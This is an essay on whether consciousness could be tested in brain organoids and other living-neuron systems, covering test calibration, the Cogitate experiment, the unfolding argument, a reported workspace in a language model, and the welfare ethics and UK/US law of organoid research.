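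A spinal cord can adapt in a similar way. James Grau and colleagues studied rats whose spinal cords had been cut off from the brain, giving them a shock to one leg whenever it hung down. These rats learned to keep the leg raised for longer, but rats that received the same shocks regardless of what their legs did did not. People with a completely severed spinal cord report feeling nothing below the injury, so most scientists assume that the rats' spinal cords learned without any experience. Small computer programs can also learn new combinations and link events separated by a gap in time.

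A conscious system can fail the test because it lacks the necessary memory. Clark and Squire also tested patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus. These patients were fully awake and could talk about the tone and the puff as they happened, but they did not learn to blink at the tone when there was a gap between it and the puff.

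## How much a positive or negative result would show

Nobody can calibrate a consciousness test for organoids, that is, check it against cases whose true answer is already known, because nobody knows whether any organoid is conscious. People trust a pregnancy test because it has been calibrated. Its makers tried it on many women and found out by other means which of them were pregnant, so they know how often it misses a pregnancy and how often it reports one that doesn't exist.

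### Tests confirmed only in people

Casarotto's team could check the perturbational complexity index (PCI) against people's reports of their experiences. Albantakis (2025) argues in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that all theories of consciousness depend on this kind of check. She holds that people can validate a theory only through their own experience, and so only in healthy adults who can report it.

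Using a test outside that group is an extrapolation, and it gets less secure as the subject becomes less like a talking adult. A patient who can't respond still has a human brain that was once awake. A mouse has a smaller brain, but it still has senses, a body and behaviour. A lone organoid has little in common with a person except its cells. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for testing the two theories in monkeys and mice, which would be a useful intermediate step.

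Researchers could still estimate how often a test gives false positives by running it on tissue that hardly anyone thinks is conscious, such as a retina or a rat's severed spinal cord. The retina's response to a missing flash already shows that false positives are possible. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) would object to some of these cases, though, because they think almost any tissue with feedback loops has a trace of experience. Estimating how often a test misses consciousness is harder, because that would require tissue in a dish that everyone agreed was conscious.

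### An example with invented numbers

The numbers below are invented, and no real test of organoids has known values for any of them. Suppose that 2% of a certain kind of organoid are conscious. Suppose also that a test detects 80% of the conscious ones, but wrongly passes 20% of the others. A laboratory that tested 1,000 organoids would expect these results:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
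| Conscious | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not conscious | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 212 | 788 | 1,000 |

If 20 of 1,000 organoids were conscious and a test gave the right answer for 80% of both conscious and unconscious organoids, 212 would pass, but only 16 of those would be conscious. Most passes would be false because unconscious organoids are so much more common. A pass would therefore raise the probability that an organoid is conscious from 2% to about 7.5%, and a fail would lower it to about 0.5%.

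How much a pass would show depends heavily on the test's false-positive rate, which is the number researchers would find hardest to agree on. A pass would raise the probability that an organoid is conscious to about 25% if the test wrongly passed 5% of unconscious organoids, but to only about 3% if it wrongly passed 50%.

Passing more tests would raise the probability, but probably by less than if the tests' errors were unrelated. A culture that learns sequences without feeling anything could pass several of Dehaene and Melloni's eight tests for the same reason, and the later passes would then add little. If the errors were unrelated and each test were as accurate as the first, passing two would raise the probability to about 25%, and passing three would raise it to about 57%.

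The 2% starting estimate is also an opinion, and theorists' estimates vary widely. The next table changes only this estimate and keeps the test's original accuracy.

| Estimate before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 95% | 99% | 83% |

A supporter of IIT might start near the bottom of the table, and someone who thinks consciousness requires a body might start near the top. After the same failed test, the first could reasonably still think the organoid was probably conscious, and the second could reasonably still think it almost certainly wasn't.

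### What a pass or a fail would do to the theories

A result could also change how much confidence a theory deserves, as Lavazza hoped when he proposed organoids as a test bed. For example, a lone cortical organoid could be given one of the harder pulse tests.

| Theory | If the organoid passed | If it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) | Either a small piece of tissue can form a workspace, or the test doesn't require one | As expected, but most other theories lead to the same expectation |
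| IIT | No support, because a system with no phi could pass | No damage, because a conscious system could fail |
| Recurrent processing, read loosely | Fits the theory | Local feedback may not be enough, or the pulses were unsuitable |
| Higher-order theories | The tissue can learn patterns without representing its own states | As expected |
| Views that require a living body | The test detects processing and not experience | As expected |

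In most rows, a theorist can accept either result without changing their mind. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out over a century ago that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also relies on assumptions about the equipment and the method. A surprising result may mean that one of those assumptions is wrong, rather than the hypothesis. Here, the doubtful assumption is that the test detects consciousness.

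A positive result would create the most difficulty for GNWT. Dehaene and his colleagues use the brain's response to a break in a global pattern as a sign that a patient is conscious. If a lone organoid gave a comparable response, they could say that it had a workspace, which would surprise nearly everyone, or that the response doesn't require one, which would weaken the case for using the test in hospitals.

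### What happened when predictions failed in people

The Cogitate Consortium, an international group of laboratories, has tried to expose GNWT and IIT to this kind of risk in experiments on human volunteers. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, Nature) reports the results. The consortium's website, ARC-COGITATE, lists Dehaene as the proponent of GNWT, and Giulio Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch as the proponents of IIT. The proponents helped to set the predictions, and what would count as a failure, before other researchers collected and analysed the data.

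The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image stayed on the screen for half a second, one second or a second and a half. Some participants lay in brain scanners, others sat under sensors that measure the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were patients who had electrodes inside their skulls. The two theories gave different predictions:

- According to GNWT, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, should respond briefly when an image appears and again when it disappears, because the workspace has to update both times.
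- According to IIT, activity at the back of the cortex should last as long as the image does, and areas there should stay synchronised throughout.

In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes picked up a response when an image appeared. None showed the predicted pair of responses, although a looser search later found one electrode with a similar pattern that came too early. Activity there showed whether a patient was looking at a face or an object, but not which way the face was turned, which the patient could plainly see.

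IIT did better on duration, since 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the image was visible. But the theory's proponents had also predicted sustained synchrony at high frequencies, and the areas synchronised only briefly and mainly at low ones.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that the consortium declined to name a winner and that supporters of GNWT have published their own interpretation of the data. Koch wrote in Scientific American that the contest was unresolved but had "dethroned" the prefrontal cortex, a conclusion that favors his side. In 1998 he bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that scientists would find the brain's signature of consciousness within 25 years. He lost the bet and paid.

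Supporters of either theory can explain away its failure. A supporter of GNWT could say that volunteers had lost interest by the time an image disappeared, so its disappearance never reached the workspace. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* rules out another excuse, that the equipment was too insensitive, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the image appeared. A supporter of IIT could point out that one of the synchrony analyses relied on electrodes in only four patients. Ferrante and colleagues had warned more broadly that, because the experiment tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness, theorists could change the location and keep the central idea.

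Proponents could not rescue a theory from an organoid result by moving it to the front or back of the cortex, because an organoid has neither. An experiment on one would have to test broadcasting or integration directly. But nobody doubted that the volunteers in the Cogitate experiment saw the faces, whereas theorists could always question whether an organoid had any experience to explain. If proponents wrote down beforehand which tissues they would accept as conscious, and on what evidence, it would at least be harder for them to change their minds afterwards.

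### The unfolding argument

Another objection to IIT would apply even if every experiment went well. Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the unfolding argument in 2019. It generalises the lamp example, in which a row of units did the same job as a loop.

1. For any network with loops, engineers could in principle build one without loops that gives the same output for every input. They would do it by adding layers.
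2. Evidence about consciousness reaches scientists as output, such as speech or a pressed button.
3. A looped brain and its unfolded copy would therefore give the same evidence in every experiment.
4. According to IIT, the looped brain is conscious and the copy is not.
5. If reports count as evidence, the copy's reports count against IIT. If they don't, no experiment can support the theory or refute it.

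The argument also applies to recurrent processing theory, which *When philosophical nuance matters* groups with IIT as a causal-structure theory. Supporters of both theories tie consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another, but accept that the parts need not be neurons. Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel later extended the argument to any substitution that changes a system's mechanism without changing its reports.

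Albantakis replies that the critics leave out first-person experience. A healthy adult who says "I see red" can check the report against what they see. If IIT is right, the unfolded copy would produce the same words without experiencing anything, so its report would not be the same kind of evidence. *Time consciousness* instead traces the dispute to the unfolding argument's assumption that processing is a step from an input at one moment to an output at a later one. That assumption leaves little room for the way experience extends through time.

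The first-person reply seems right about how people know that they are conscious. It is weaker as a defence of IIT, because the copy would insist, in the same words, that it had checked its reports against its experience. An outside observer would still have to decide which of the two to believe. Albantakis accepts that the theory's credibility has to come from tests in people. IIT predicts that changing the connections within the relevant part of the brain should change experience even if the neurons' activity stays the same, and researchers can test that by asking volunteers what they notice.

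Suppose engineers used narrow channels to build two cultures from the same cells, one with loops and one in which signals travelled only forwards, and trained both to give the same responses. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) might well differ between them, because it measures how activity spreads inside the tissue, not just its output. That would show that the cultures differed in the way that matters to integrated information theory (IIT). It would not show that the difference matters to experience, because the evidence linking such differences to experience comes from human reports, and the cultures can't report anything.

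### What carries over to silicon

Calibration aside, living-neuron systems test architecture while keeping the substrate fixed. An organoid has living neurons but not a brain's architecture, so even knowing for certain whether one is conscious would not show whether a faithful silicon copy of a brain would be. The table lists four simple views of what consciousness needs.

| What consciousness needs | Is the organoid conscious? | Is the silicon brain conscious? |
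|---|---|---|
| Living neurons, however arranged | Yes | No |
| A brain's architecture, in any material | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No |
| Either one | Yes | Yes |

If the organoid is conscious, the first and last views remain possible, and if it isn't, the middle two do. Either way, the two remaining views disagree about silicon. An experiment in which three linked organoids became conscious and single ones did not would also leave that disagreement unsettled. It would show that the arrangement matters when the parts are neurons, but not whether the same arrangement of chips would be conscious.

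Such a result could still guide work on machines indirectly. For example, if consciousness in living tissue turned out to depend on broadcasting, a functionalist would know which feature to look for in software. But the result would not show that the material makes no difference, which the functionalist assumes. SciTechDaily's *We May Never Know if AI Is Conscious, Says Cambridge Philosopher* quotes Tom McClelland, who thinks there is no evidence either that the right computational structure is enough for consciousness or that consciousness is essentially biological. He thinks a viable test is at least "an intellectual revolution away".

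### A workspace in a language model

Some researchers have instead started with a silicon system that seems to share part of the brain's architecture. In 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported a structure like a global workspace inside Claude, the company's language model. They looked for internal patterns that the model could put into words, whether or not it did. These patterns, which they call the J-space, account for less than a tenth of the variation in activity in any layer of the model, but many of its other circuits use them.

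The researchers could also change the contents of the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage, the J-space contained the idea "Spanish". After they swapped this for "French", the model named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello. But it kept writing the passage in Spanish, which suggests that its routine word prediction did not depend on the J-space.

Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark. They define consciousness as the entry of information into the workspace, and conclude that the model has many of the ingredients. They consider the brain's long-range neurons an implementation detail, "largely irrelevant" to whether machines can achieve conscious processing. They also list important differences. The model has no body, forms no lasting memories of its conversations, and has little of the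 self-sustaining activity found in a resting brain.

They suggested giving the model two of the tests researchers have proposed for organoids, the local-global test and trace conditioning. Anthropic tried a version of trace conditioning in which the first word of a sequence determined the last. Removing the J-space made the model worse at completing sequences with a long gap between the two words, but not those without one. The result is preliminary, and Anthropic removed the J-space on purpose, so it is better evidence about what the J-space does than about whether the model feels anything.

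A language model and an organoid could therefore get the same results on the same tests. A critic could say that the model's workspace refutes GNWT, because the model obviously has no experience. Dehaene and Naccache reply that belief in an extra ingredient found only in biological brains will fade as scientists explain how information becomes conscious. The experiment shows that something like a workspace can arise in silicon, but the two sides disagree about whether that is enough for consciousness. Both positions depend on a prior view about whether consciousness requires a biological substrate.

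### Biology as the default

*Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026), published in Nature in October 2026, concludes that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is (quoted in Fleming, 2026, *Unconscious by default?*). It relies on the difference between intelligence and consciousness, on objections to computational functionalism, and on theories that make consciousness depend on its substrate.

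Fleming, a cognitive neuroscientist, objects to defining intelligence so broadly that it covers anything a system does. Any ability that an experimenter could measure would then count as intelligence and never as evidence of consciousness, which he says rules out conscious AI by argument rather than by experiment. If detecting a broken pattern is only intelligence when software does it, the same should hold when neurons do it, and most of the tests proposed for organoids would have no bearing on consciousness. Someone could reply that the same ability is better evidence in living tissue, because living brains are the only known cases of consciousness. That may be reasonable, but it assumes that the substrate matters, so the test result can't be evidence that it does.

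Fleming and the philosopher Nicholas Shea treat it as an open empirical question whether abilities such as planning or imagination need biological detail. To help answer it, researchers could record from a culture of living neurons that had learned a task, build a simulation with the same connections, and see whether the simulation learned as well. If it didn't, they could add biological details until it did. This would test fairly directly whether the substrate matters, but only for learning. Fleming also doubts that a biological feature, once identified, would be impossible to reproduce in silicon.

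In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that conscious AI is unlikely on current trends but becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. On that view, people should worry more about consciousness in a computer built from living neurons than in a language model, even if the computer performs far worse.

### If governments banned conscious machines

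The philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed in 2021 that governments ban research that aims at artificial consciousness, or knowingly risks it, until 2050, because such machines might suffer. The Good Determinist (2026), in *Why and How Not to Build a Conscious Robot*, likewise argues that developers should not give AI systems the abilities that go with consciousness in animals. Metzinger's ban would cover "post-biotic" systems, so it seems to leave out living tissue. Organoids could then replace machines in experiments on whether feedback or broadcasting matters in living neurons, but not in experiments on whether silicon can be conscious. The exemption would also be hard to defend, because many theorists consider living neurons a more likely basis for experience than chips. Metzinger has one reason to treat the cases differently, which is that developers could copy a suffering program millions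 of times, while laboratories have to grow each organoid.

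## Could these systems be harmed?

Metzinger wants to ban conscious machines because they might suffer, but a system could be conscious without being sentient. A system that only experienced a faint glow, for example, could not suffer. Public debate about organoids often misses this distinction. In October 2019, Elan Ohayon, director of the Green Neuroscience Laboratory in San Diego, warned that scientists were "perilously close" to crossing an ethical line. The Swaddle reported this as a suggestion that organoids "may be somewhat sentient or able to feel pain", and Technology Networks' *Cutting Through the Headlines* (2019) called some of the headlines inflammatory.

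A headline of that kind merges four questions:

1. Is the system conscious?
2. Can any of its experiences feel good or bad?
3. Does it have interests, so that things can go better or worse for it?
4. What do researchers owe it while they don't know?

Answering yes to one question doesn't guarantee a yes to the next, as the faint glow shows. Interests may not require consciousness. Kreitmair points out in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research* that doctors generally think patients in a permanent vegetative state still matter morally, although these patients will never be conscious again. The last question needs an answer even if nobody can answer the others, because laboratories are already growing the tissue.

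### The call for a halt and the reply to it

According to The Swaddle, Ohayon and his colleagues wanted to halt all brain organoid research and its funding until scientists agreed on checks and balances. Big Think (2019) quotes Ohayon making a narrower statement, "We don't want people doing research where there is potential for something to suffer." His group also presented a computational study meant to help scientists tell when an organoid becomes conscious. He did not think organoids could have human thoughts or emotions, but he thought they could probably "perceive or react to things".

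Perceiving is very different from reacting, which even a Venus flytrap does. Ohayon also relied on the resemblance between activity in organoids and in developing animals, which is weak evidence for the same reason as the comparison with premature babies. A ban on all research with any potential for suffering would also be hard to limit. Under integrated information theory (IIT), almost any living network has some potential for experience, so the ban might cover every organoid and much research on insects.

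The usual reply is that present organoids lack the circuits that experience needs. *Brain organoids, consciousness, ethics and moral status* (Jeziorski, Brandt and colleagues, 2023) drew on a 2019 meeting of neuroscientists, philosophers and ethicists in California. It found no reason to believe that organoids, as of 2022, were conscious "in any meaningful sense". The word "meaningful" probably matters, because one co-author, Koch, has suggested that certain organoids have enough phi to indicate consciousness. Another co-author, Muotri, co-founded a company that works with organoids.

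The reply supports the work that laboratories were doing in 2022, but Jeziorski and colleagues acknowledge that this support doesn't extend to whatever laboratories build next. They expect the search for better models of disease to produce organoids that are more likely to be conscious, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, researchers testing a new painkiller would want tissue whose activity resembles that of a brain in pain, and a closer resemblance would make the tissue both more useful and more worrying.

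### Why consciousness might matter, and how much

Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake and not only because it is useful or belongs to somebody. Kreitmair sets out the usual argument for linking moral status to consciousness. Pleasure and suffering are good or bad in themselves, so a being that can have them has some value too. Consciousness is therefore enough for some moral status, though perhaps not for the full status that people have. She suspects consciousness is the main source of any moral status an organoid has, because few people worry about the moral status of a liver organoid.

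It is tempting to go further and let a measurement decide how much protection an organoid should get:

1. The more conscious something is, the more moral status it has.
2. The more moral status it has, the more protection researchers owe it.
3. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how conscious something is.
4. So an organoid's PCI tells researchers how much protection it deserves.

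Kreitmair rejects this argument because she thinks consciousness has no degrees. There is either something it is like to be a system or there isn't. She quotes Bayne and his colleagues, who say that a sighted person may be conscious of more than a blind person but is not more conscious. In her view, moral status depends on what a being can experience. She imagines two creatures that can't move or do anything. One can experience only light or dark, and the other has a thousand possible experiences. She thinks the death of the second would be the greater loss.

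If she is right, researchers need to know the content of an organoid's experience, but PCI is designed to reduce the brain's response to a single number. The other main theories don't help enough. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), for instance, a brain region may be active during conscious experience, but that doesn't tell an outsider exactly what the experience is like. Kreitmair concludes that facts about consciousness will probably never be enough to set the rules for organoid research. Someone will have to judge how much risk of error is tolerable.

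Kreitmair's point about PCI holds even for people who believe in degrees of consciousness, because a high score would not distinguish tissue in agony from tissue that saw only grey. Her ranking of beings by their repertoire of possible experiences is more doubtful. A creature that could feel only agony would have a very small repertoire, but most people would want to protect it before one that could see a thousand colours and never minded any of them. Kreitmair hesitates to give pain special weight, partly because it may be less bad for a being with no sense of time passing. That is possible, but a moment of pain seems bad while it lasts, whether or not the sufferer remembers the moment before.

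Lomax Boyd, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, and his co-author Lipshitz base an entity's moral status on four qualities: an evaluative stance (some things matter to it), self-directedness, agency and concern with others. They connect these qualities to dimensions of consciousness that scientists already study in animals, such as how finely an animal evaluates things and how its experience extends through time. They suggest adapting the animal experiments for organoids.

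One experiment of this kind uses an ambiguous signal. A mouse learns that one tone brings food and another brings something unpleasant, then hears a tone halfway between. Mice in a bad state are more likely to expect the unpleasant outcome. An organoid version might use a pattern of pulses halfway between two familiar ones. This would give researchers more than a single score, but a small computer program can also learn to treat an ambiguous signal as a sign of something bad, so the calibration problem remains. Boyd and Lipshitz themselves think it is too soon to attribute any moral status to organoids.

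### Acting under uncertainty

Birch and Browning proposed in 2021 that uncertainty should not prevent proportionate steps to protect organoids' welfare. Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if there is a realistic possibility that it can feel and scientists know enough about it to design sensible precautions. Proportionate steps can include simple precautions for unlikely cases, with more burdensome ones reserved for serious candidates, such as an organoid with a working midbrain.

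Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, go further and recommend assuming that organoids are conscious, because theorists disagree and wrongly denying that organoids are conscious could harm them. Researchers can then ask what kinds of experience the tissue might have, which the paper considers a more tractable question. Its analogy is a closed box that smells of vanilla. If someone knows that the box contains ice cream, the smell is good evidence that the ice cream is vanilla. Otherwise, the box might contain a cake or perfume. Similarly, a response to light is poor evidence that an organoid is conscious, but if it is conscious, the response suggests that it might have something like visual experience.

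Niikawa and colleagues then adapt a set of rules from the ethicists Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu. Their version applies to organoids that might have good or bad experiences:

1. The benefits must justify the possible harm, and estimates of harm should err on the high side.
2. Researchers should use these organoids only when tissue that can't feel won't do.
3. They should use as few as possible.
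4. They should cause no more harm than the work requires.
5. They should not build in more capacity for suffering than the work requires.
6. Severe, lasting harm needs a critically important purpose.
7. Researchers should rank organoids by how sophisticated their feelings might be and use the lowest-ranked kind that will serve.

The assumption of consciousness is provisional. Researchers may drop it for a type of system if keeping it would do people great harm, for example by blocking a treatment, and if most theories imply that the system isn't conscious. They could probably drop it for a lone cortical organoid if it seriously held back medicine, since most of the main theories imply that such an organoid isn't conscious. Dropping it would be harder to justify for a more complex assembloid or an animal with a graft. Counting theories is a crude method, though, because some are more plausible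 than others and several share the same assumptions.

Wood puts the burden of proof on sceptics, according to Live Science's *Tiny 'brains' grown in the lab could become conscious and feel pain*. Current tests can't rule out consciousness, so nobody could meet that burden with them. Birch's approach seems more workable because it only requires deciding which precautions a given risk justifies.

### Pain with and without a signal

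Pain usually involves both detecting damage and having an unpleasant experience, but one can occur without the other. A severed spinal cord can respond to a shock that the person doesn't feel. In a rare condition called pain asymbolia, people recognise that a pinprick is painful but don't mind it.

Stanford's sensory-pathway assembloid has some of what is needed to detect harm but lacks the regions that seem to make pain unpleasant in people, which is a good reason to doubt that it suffers. Lavazza told Live Science that assembloids could feel pain if they had the necessary circuits, even without pain-sensing neurons. If he is right, any emotional circuits added later would be more worrying than the sensory neurons.

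Cutting or probing an organoid is unlikely to hurt it, because brain tissue has no pain sensors. Browning and Veit (2023) add in *The welfare of brain organoids* that pain might still arise without an external signal, as when people feel pain in an amputated limb. Boyd told Live Science that an organoid with the internal architecture to represent pain would need no signal from outside. Wood replied that phantom pain may depend on remembering the limb. Some people born without a limb report sensations in the missing limb, so memory may not always be necessary, but unlike organoids, these people have an ordinary brain and the rest of a body.

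Boyd's claim is about organoids with such an architecture, and nobody has shown that any existing organoid has one. Croxford and Bayne's point about representation also applies, since neural firing that resembles the firing seen in pain may not represent pain.

Browning and Veit look for three signs that a conscious organoid could feel good or bad: pathways like those that produce pleasure or distress in people, learning from reward and punishment, and the use of chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin. They doubt that an organoid could feel hunger, which depends on the gut and hormones. They also cite the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who thinks people construct most emotions through learning and culture. If she is right, an organoid could have at most a few basic feelings.

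### Random pulses as punishment

If DishBrain's cultures could feel anything, the random, higher-voltage pulses after each miss would be an obvious source of distress. The cultures that received these pulses improved at the game, and Browning and Veit count learning from punishment as a sign of good or bad experience. But they apply this only to tissue that is already a plausible candidate for consciousness, and under most theories a single layer of cells is not.

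"Punishment" here describes an effect on behaviour, which the pulses could have without causing any feeling. Even if the cells did feel something, nobody knows whether the noise was unpleasant, or whether the regular burst after a hit was worse. Researchers could test whether a culture learns to avoid the noise by letting it cut the noise short. But learning to do so might not mean the noise felt unpleasant, since rats' severed spinal cords also learned to avoid shocks.

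Experimenters can reduce the risk of harm without settling these questions. Silence after a miss is gentler than noise, though it apparently trains the neurons less effectively. The best test of the free energy principle would change only the order of the pulses, so it would also show whether the higher voltage was necessary. If it wasn't, laboratories could stop using it.

### The animal around the graft

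Most scientists think rats and mice are conscious, so the welfare of a host animal matters whether or not the graft feels anything. The host goes through brain surgery, and Revah's rats also lacked a thymus, which leaves an animal prone to infection. Grafts could also cause seizures, poor movement or the signs of fear and anxiety seen in some grafted mice. Researchers have better reason to expect these harms than the human-like mind that many people worry human tissue could give an animal. Unlike an organoid in a dish, an animal can show distress in its behaviour, and welfare scientists have long experience of measuring that distress.

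Theorists disagree about whether apallial mice, which lack a cortex, feel anything. If these mice feel nothing, a successful human graft might give them the ability to suffer. If they do feel, they could suffer with or without a graft, and researchers have deliberately deprived them of half their brain. Either way, treating the missing cortex as a reason for less care would be unsafe.

### Thousands of short lives

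A laboratory can grow thousands of cultures and throw each away after a few weeks. If there is a 0.1% chance that a certain type of culture can suffer, and a company uses 10,000 of them, the expected number of sufferers is ten. But cultures grown in the same way are probably alike, so the realistic possibilities are that almost none of them can suffer or that almost all can. Someone who cares only about the expected number would consider this as bad as ten cultures certainly suffering, while someone who especially wants to avoid disasters would consider it worse.

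Using fewer cultures can also conflict with using simpler ones. One large assembloid might answer a question that would otherwise take a hundred flat cultures. Kreitmair's view favours the flat cultures if each could have only a few simple experiences, while the rule to use fewer cultures favours the assembloid. The number of dishes may also differ from the number of subjects, because on IIT one organoid could contain several separate experiences.

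A short life might make death less of a loss to a being with no plans, but it doesn't make pain any milder. Sharing recordings is an easy precaution, since other groups then don't have to repeat the same stimulation on new tissue.

### What a donor can agree to

Human organoids are grown from a donor's cells, and if the tissue feels nothing, the donor may be the main person whose wishes matter. Kreitmair writes that debate about most other human organoids concerns how to obtain the donor's consent. Jeziorski and colleagues note that some members of the public see donated tissue as still linked to the person it came from. The researchers also ask what donors should know before their cells become brain organoids.

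Someone who gave skin for research on autism might not expect their cells to end up in a mouse's brain or in a computer that a company rents out. They might also object to experiments designed to produce signs of consciousness or activity that resembles pain. A consent form could ask about each of these uses separately. It should also explain that withdrawing may be difficult once laboratories have shared a cell line.

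A donor's consent can't settle whether the tissue is harmed. A donor can give away cells but can't accept pain on behalf of another being that grows from those cells. An organoid that could suffer would need its own protection, even with the donor's consent.

### The anaesthetic in perfused donor brains

Consent carries more weight for a whole brain from someone who has died than for an organoid, because any experience in the brain might belong to the donor, and a donor can knowingly accept a risk to themselves. The American company Bexorg tests drugs on such brains. According to The Debrief, it pumps a blood substitute through four ports in each brain, and machines supply oxygen and remove waste. Bexorg also gives the brains propofol to suppress their electrical activity, and says they can't be conscious without neural firing.

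The technique grew out of a 2019 experiment on pig brains. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* describes how researchers restored circulation four hours after death and maintained it for six hours, during which many cellular functions returned. *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* says that consciousness could not have returned because there was no electrical activity across the brain.

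Later work shows why the drug may be necessary. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* reports that isolated pig brains regained alpha and beta waves, which also occur in awake animals, soon after the pumping started. The waves faded within three to five hours in four of the five brains perfused without a liver, but lasted for all six hours when the circuit included one. These waves don't prove consciousness, since propofol produces alpha waves in unconscious people, but they show that a brain can regain organised activity after death. A company therefore can't assume that its donor brains would stay inactive without a drug.

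Bleeding Edge Biology's *Brain Perfusion Drug Testing* points out that propofol also protects the tissue, because spontaneous firing would burn energy and destroy it. The newsletter questions whether tissue that isn't firing necessarily feels nothing. IIT's supporters have reason to share this doubt, because their theory holds that neurons that are quiet but still able to respond can contribute to experience. To rule out experience on this theory, a drug would have to stop neurons from affecting one another, and propofol does seem to disrupt such interactions in people.

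The safeguard works less well for organoids. Propofol made young cortical organoids fire more, so researchers would need to use electrodes to confirm that the tissue is silent instead of relying on the dose. A toxin that blocks the channels neurons use to fire would be more dependable. The larger problem is that a test of consciousness needs active tissue, whereas Bexorg can study drugs in a silent brain. An anaesthetic could protect an organoid between experiments and before disposal, but not during the test.

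### The best tests carry the most risk

The possibility of harm is the central difficulty in using living neurons to test theories of consciousness. To test a theory properly, researchers have to build a system that meets its sufficient conditions for experience. If the theory is true, that system is conscious. The table gives an example for each of five views, with a version that should lower the risk.

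| View | Informative preparation | Lower-risk version | What the change would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNWT | Specialised organoids that share a workspace | Fewer specialised parts, none of them for pain | The workspace may be too small to count |
| Recurrent processing | Assembloid with sensory input and connections in both directions | Touch or light neurons instead of pain neurons | Very little |
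| IIT | Two organoids with more and more connections between them | Add connections in small steps | Time, and even a lone organoid would have some experience |
| Merker's midbrain view | Midbrain tissue that combines signals about needs and surroundings | Brief sessions with mild signals | Much of the test, because needs are central to the theory |
| Views that require a living body | Human graft in a mouse without a cortex | A graft that researchers can switch off | Some time, but the host could still suffer |

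The conflict between testing a theory and avoiding harm is greatest when the theory ties experience to needs and feelings, because every version of the test must include something that might hurt. It is milder for recurrent processing theory, since a test could use touch just as well as pain. Some useful experiments avoid the conflict almost entirely. Researchers can measure how often the tests give false positives by running them on tissue that hardly anyone thinks is conscious, and they can test Aru's claimed mechanism in single cells.

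Jeziorski and colleagues propose checkpoints for the riskier experiments. If an organoid produced complex oscillations or a high PCI, they say, its researchers should at least tell their review board, proceed with caution and anaesthetise the tissue before discarding it. These signs are hard to use as stopping rules, because flat cultures also oscillate, which would trigger the checkpoint too often, and nobody has a PCI threshold for organoids. A rule would work better if a team wrote down beforehand which result would stop the work, who would decide, and what would happen to the tissue. Destroying the tissue would end any suffering, but on Kreitmair's view it could also destroy something of value.

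Researchers could build up complexity in stages, checking each addition before making the next. This follows Niikawa and colleagues' advice to use the lowest-ranked organoid that suits the experiment. But the ranking is hard to agree on. IIT's supporters would see dense connections as the dangerous step, GNWT's supporters would look for shared access among specialised parts, and Merker's supporters would worry about midbrain tissue. A cautious laboratory could pause at any step that is important under a major theory, but it would have to pause often.

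Leaving out pain circuits is the easiest precaution and probably gives the most protection for the effort, because most theories can be tested without them. But distress need not involve pain, and nobody knows which circuits would be enough for fear or discomfort in tissue without a body. The precaution is also not an option for scientists studying pain itself.

Lavazza doesn't think consciousness would rule out experiments on organoids, since scientists already experiment on conscious animals such as mice. Boyd would give conscious organoids oversight similar to that for laboratory animals. It would be odd to protect a barely conscious organoid more strictly than a mouse. But researchers can usually tell when a mouse is in pain and do something about it, which is the most important part of protecting it. They wouldn't know what signs to look for in an organoid, so they couldn't protect it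 in this way even if they were willing to treat it like a mouse.

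## Guidance and law that apply now

No major research country seems to have passed a statute on neural organoids. Older laws on embryos, donated tissue and laboratory animals cover some of the steps, and professional and ethics bodies have written advice about the rest. In Britain, for example, a scientist needs a personal licence, a project licence and a licensed building to operate on a mouse, but none of these to grow an assembloid and test it for signs of consciousness.

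### Where UK and US law stops

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Human Tissue Act 2004 requires anyone who stores cells from a person's body for research to have the donor's consent and usually a licence. But the Act excludes material created outside the body. According to *Neural organoids*, a report that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published in May 2026, this means the Act covers a skin sample but doesn't cover organoids or the stem cells that a laboratory makes from the sample.

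Similarly, embryo law stops applying once researchers have taken an embryo apart and made a line of stem cells from it. A committee at the UK Stem Cell Bank then reviews projects that use the line, but the bank is not a statutory regulator, and the committee does not oversee lines made from adult cells. The Health Research Authority, which oversees the ethics review of health studies, draws the same boundary and covers organoid work only if the work involves people or their tissue (HRA, 2026).

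British animal law covers living vertebrates and cephalopods. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 also covers crabs, lobsters and their relatives, but it only lets a committee examine how government policy affects animals and doesn't license experiments. An organoid with a million neurons doesn't count as an animal under that Act, though a lobster, with roughly 100,000, does.

The United States has a similar gap. Stanford law professor Greely says in Prabhune's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* that organoids are neither human subjects nor animals, so the committees that protect those two groups have no authority over them. Federal rules restrict the use of public money to create or destroy embryos and limit which embryonic stem cell lines it can support. Organoids grown from reprogrammed adult cells are largely unregulated at the federal level.

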